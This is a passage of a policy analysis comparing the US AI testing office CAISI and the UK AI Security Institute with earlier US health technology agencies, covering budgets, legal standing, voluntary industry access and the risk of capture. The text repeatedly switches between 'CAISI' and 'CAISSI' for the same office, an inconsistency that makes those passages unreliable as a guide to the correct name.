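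The president's budget is the clearest difference from 1981, when the White House requested nothing for the Center. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration proposed to raise CAISSI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 positions to the 93 in NIST's whole AI program. Of the increase, $11 million would go to rapid testing and $5 million to research and published evaluations. NIST expected to publish eight reports on leading models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the proposed total as $28 million, apparently because it counts an inflation adjustment as part of the increase. Both figures exceed the $20 million ceiling in Obernolte's bill.

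The same budget would cut NIST's quantum research by 32 percent and its biotechnology research by 35 percent. House appropriators have proposed $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, $118.5 million less than in fiscal 2026, so a larger CAISI would probably mean less money for other NIST scientists. NIH's defenders fought the National Center for Health Care Technology over much smaller sums.

CAISSI has not received the increase. Congress has not finished its spending bills for fiscal 2027, and a stopgap law keeps agencies at existing levels until December 11. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Appropriations Committee, expects another stopgap "until sometime in February or March" (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, lists six teams, none of which is hiring.

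### Who sees the results?

No company has to give CAISI a model. In May 2026 the office announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* emphasizes that Obernolte's bill would keep cooperation with industry voluntary.

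Developers sometimes act on the results. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. But a company that disagrees with CAISI can release its model anyway.

The public has learned less from CAISSI lately, though it still publishes some work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain systems performed. However, NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on August 14, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. The models named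 in CAISSI's recent public assessments are Chinese.

This pattern has an innocent explanation. Several of these Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them without the developer's permission, and CAISI's duties include assessing foreign systems. But criticizing a Chinese competitor also carries no risk of losing an American company's cooperation. The published reports alone don't show which reason matters more.

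CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. Its director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. NIST's head now runs it as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although NIST says CAISI reports directly to NIST's director. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

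Officials could alter CAISI's findings. NIST's description of the center's duties contains no rule like the one that kept officials from changing AHCPR's guidelines. The health department did change AHRQ's first disparities report, but nobody has shown that the White House has altered a CAISI finding.

### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the British institute inside a government department, without an act of Parliament. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. Washington made a similar change of emphasis a few months later.

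By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its budget was roughly $80 million a year, judging by an ABC News report that the $10 million budget of CAISI, the American office, is about one-eighth of the British one. Companies gave the institute access voluntarily. Labour had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The institute tells developers about weaknesses it finds, advises ministers, and published a broad review of its test results in December 2025. It has also tested models jointly with CAISI.

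Like NICE, the UK's AI safety institute is fairly safe from a hostile vote in Parliament as long as ministers want to keep it. But a new government could close it more easily than NICE because it wasn't established by statute.

### How the institutes compare with the health agencies

The table compares the two institutes with the Center and AHCPR as they were when Congress considered ending their funding. The parallels are inferences from the separate histories of these bodies, and the entries on links, defenders and rivals are judgments.

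| | The Center, 1981 | AHCPR, 1995 | CAISSI, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in law | Its own act | Its own act | None, though a House committee has approved a bill | Ministers created it without an act |
| Source of money | Yearly appropriation | Yearly appropriation for 85 percent | Up to $10 million from NIST's yearly appropriation | Government budget, about $80 million a year |
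| Link to a decision with consequences | Strong: Medicare nearly always took its advice | Moderate: guidelines for doctors and advice to Medicare | Weak: developers may ignore it, but it has a role in federal purchasing | Weak: it advises developers and ministers |
| Organized defenders | Hardly any | Researchers and some lawmakers | Lawmakers of both parties and at least one developer | Governments of both main parties |
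| Rival offices | NIH | NIH, which helped pay for it | Possibly a White House task force and the Energy Department's laboratories | No obvious one |
| Dependence on the firms assessed | Low | Low | High, except for open-weight models | High, with the same exception |

CAISI seems to have a weaker legal basis than the National Center for Health Care Technology had, but stronger defenders. In the health cases, defenders mattered more than legal basis. Congress had recently renewed the National Center's authorizing law when it closed, and AHRQ had both a law and an appropriation when its grants stopped in 2025.

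CAISI's defenders are new and untested, however. In April 2026 members of the House asked appropriators to increase NIST's AI funding (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). In October Rounds and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, urged the White House to give CAISI enough money and expertise to keep up with new models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*). The following month lawmakers from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety (Wheatley, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, 2026). Lawmakers risk little by signing letters or joining caucuses. A better test will be whether they insist on CAISI's increase when it competes with other spending.

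### Where the comparison fails

Medicare could refuse to pay for a technology on the Center's advice. No public insurer pays for AI, so CAISI's findings have no comparable effect on sales. The nearest equivalent is CAISI's agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. A developer that failed such an evaluation might lose federal customers but could still sell to everyone else.

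A developer can release a model without any federal decision, and no official has to wait for CAISI's report. Companies therefore have less reason to attack CAISI, but officials also have less reason to defend it. HCFA needed the Center's advice, so the advisory work continued elsewhere after the Center closed.

AI safety institutes depend on companies for access to models, a weakness the health agencies shared to a lesser degree. Suppose CAISSI tests models from five companies and finds that one company's safeguards fail 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the others (the figures are invented). If CAISSI publishes this, the company can refuse to submit its next model, and CAISSI will be left testing models from the four safer companies. If it doesn't publish, it keeps its access, but customers don't learn of the danger. Back surgeons could complain about AHCPR's review,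 but they could not withdraw the 47 published studies it was based on. Legally requiring companies to provide access would remove most of this problem.

CAISSI has defenders in national security that the Center never had. It works with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, and Rounds chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity. But these defenders may care more about the tests than about who runs them. Rounds and Cantwell also want the Energy Department's laboratories to be able to test models. In the fall Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). If CAISSI closed, its most sensitive work could move to one of these offices, where the government would still have its tests but the public would not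 see them.

Some AI companies support federal testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, whereas the AMA fought the Center from the beginning. A good result from a federal tester can reassure customers, and a large company may prefer one federal office to many state regulators.

Support from the companies makes abolition less likely and capture more of a concern. A developer that helps CAISI get its budget and also controls its access to models could put pressure on it by threatening to withdraw its support or that access. There is no good evidence that any company has done this to change a finding.

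AI also changes much faster than surgery. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and its successor 59 days later. A finding about spinal fusion could stay useful for years, but a test of an AI model may be out of date within months. CAISSI can therefore fall badly behind by going a year without hiring, even if it keeps its budget.
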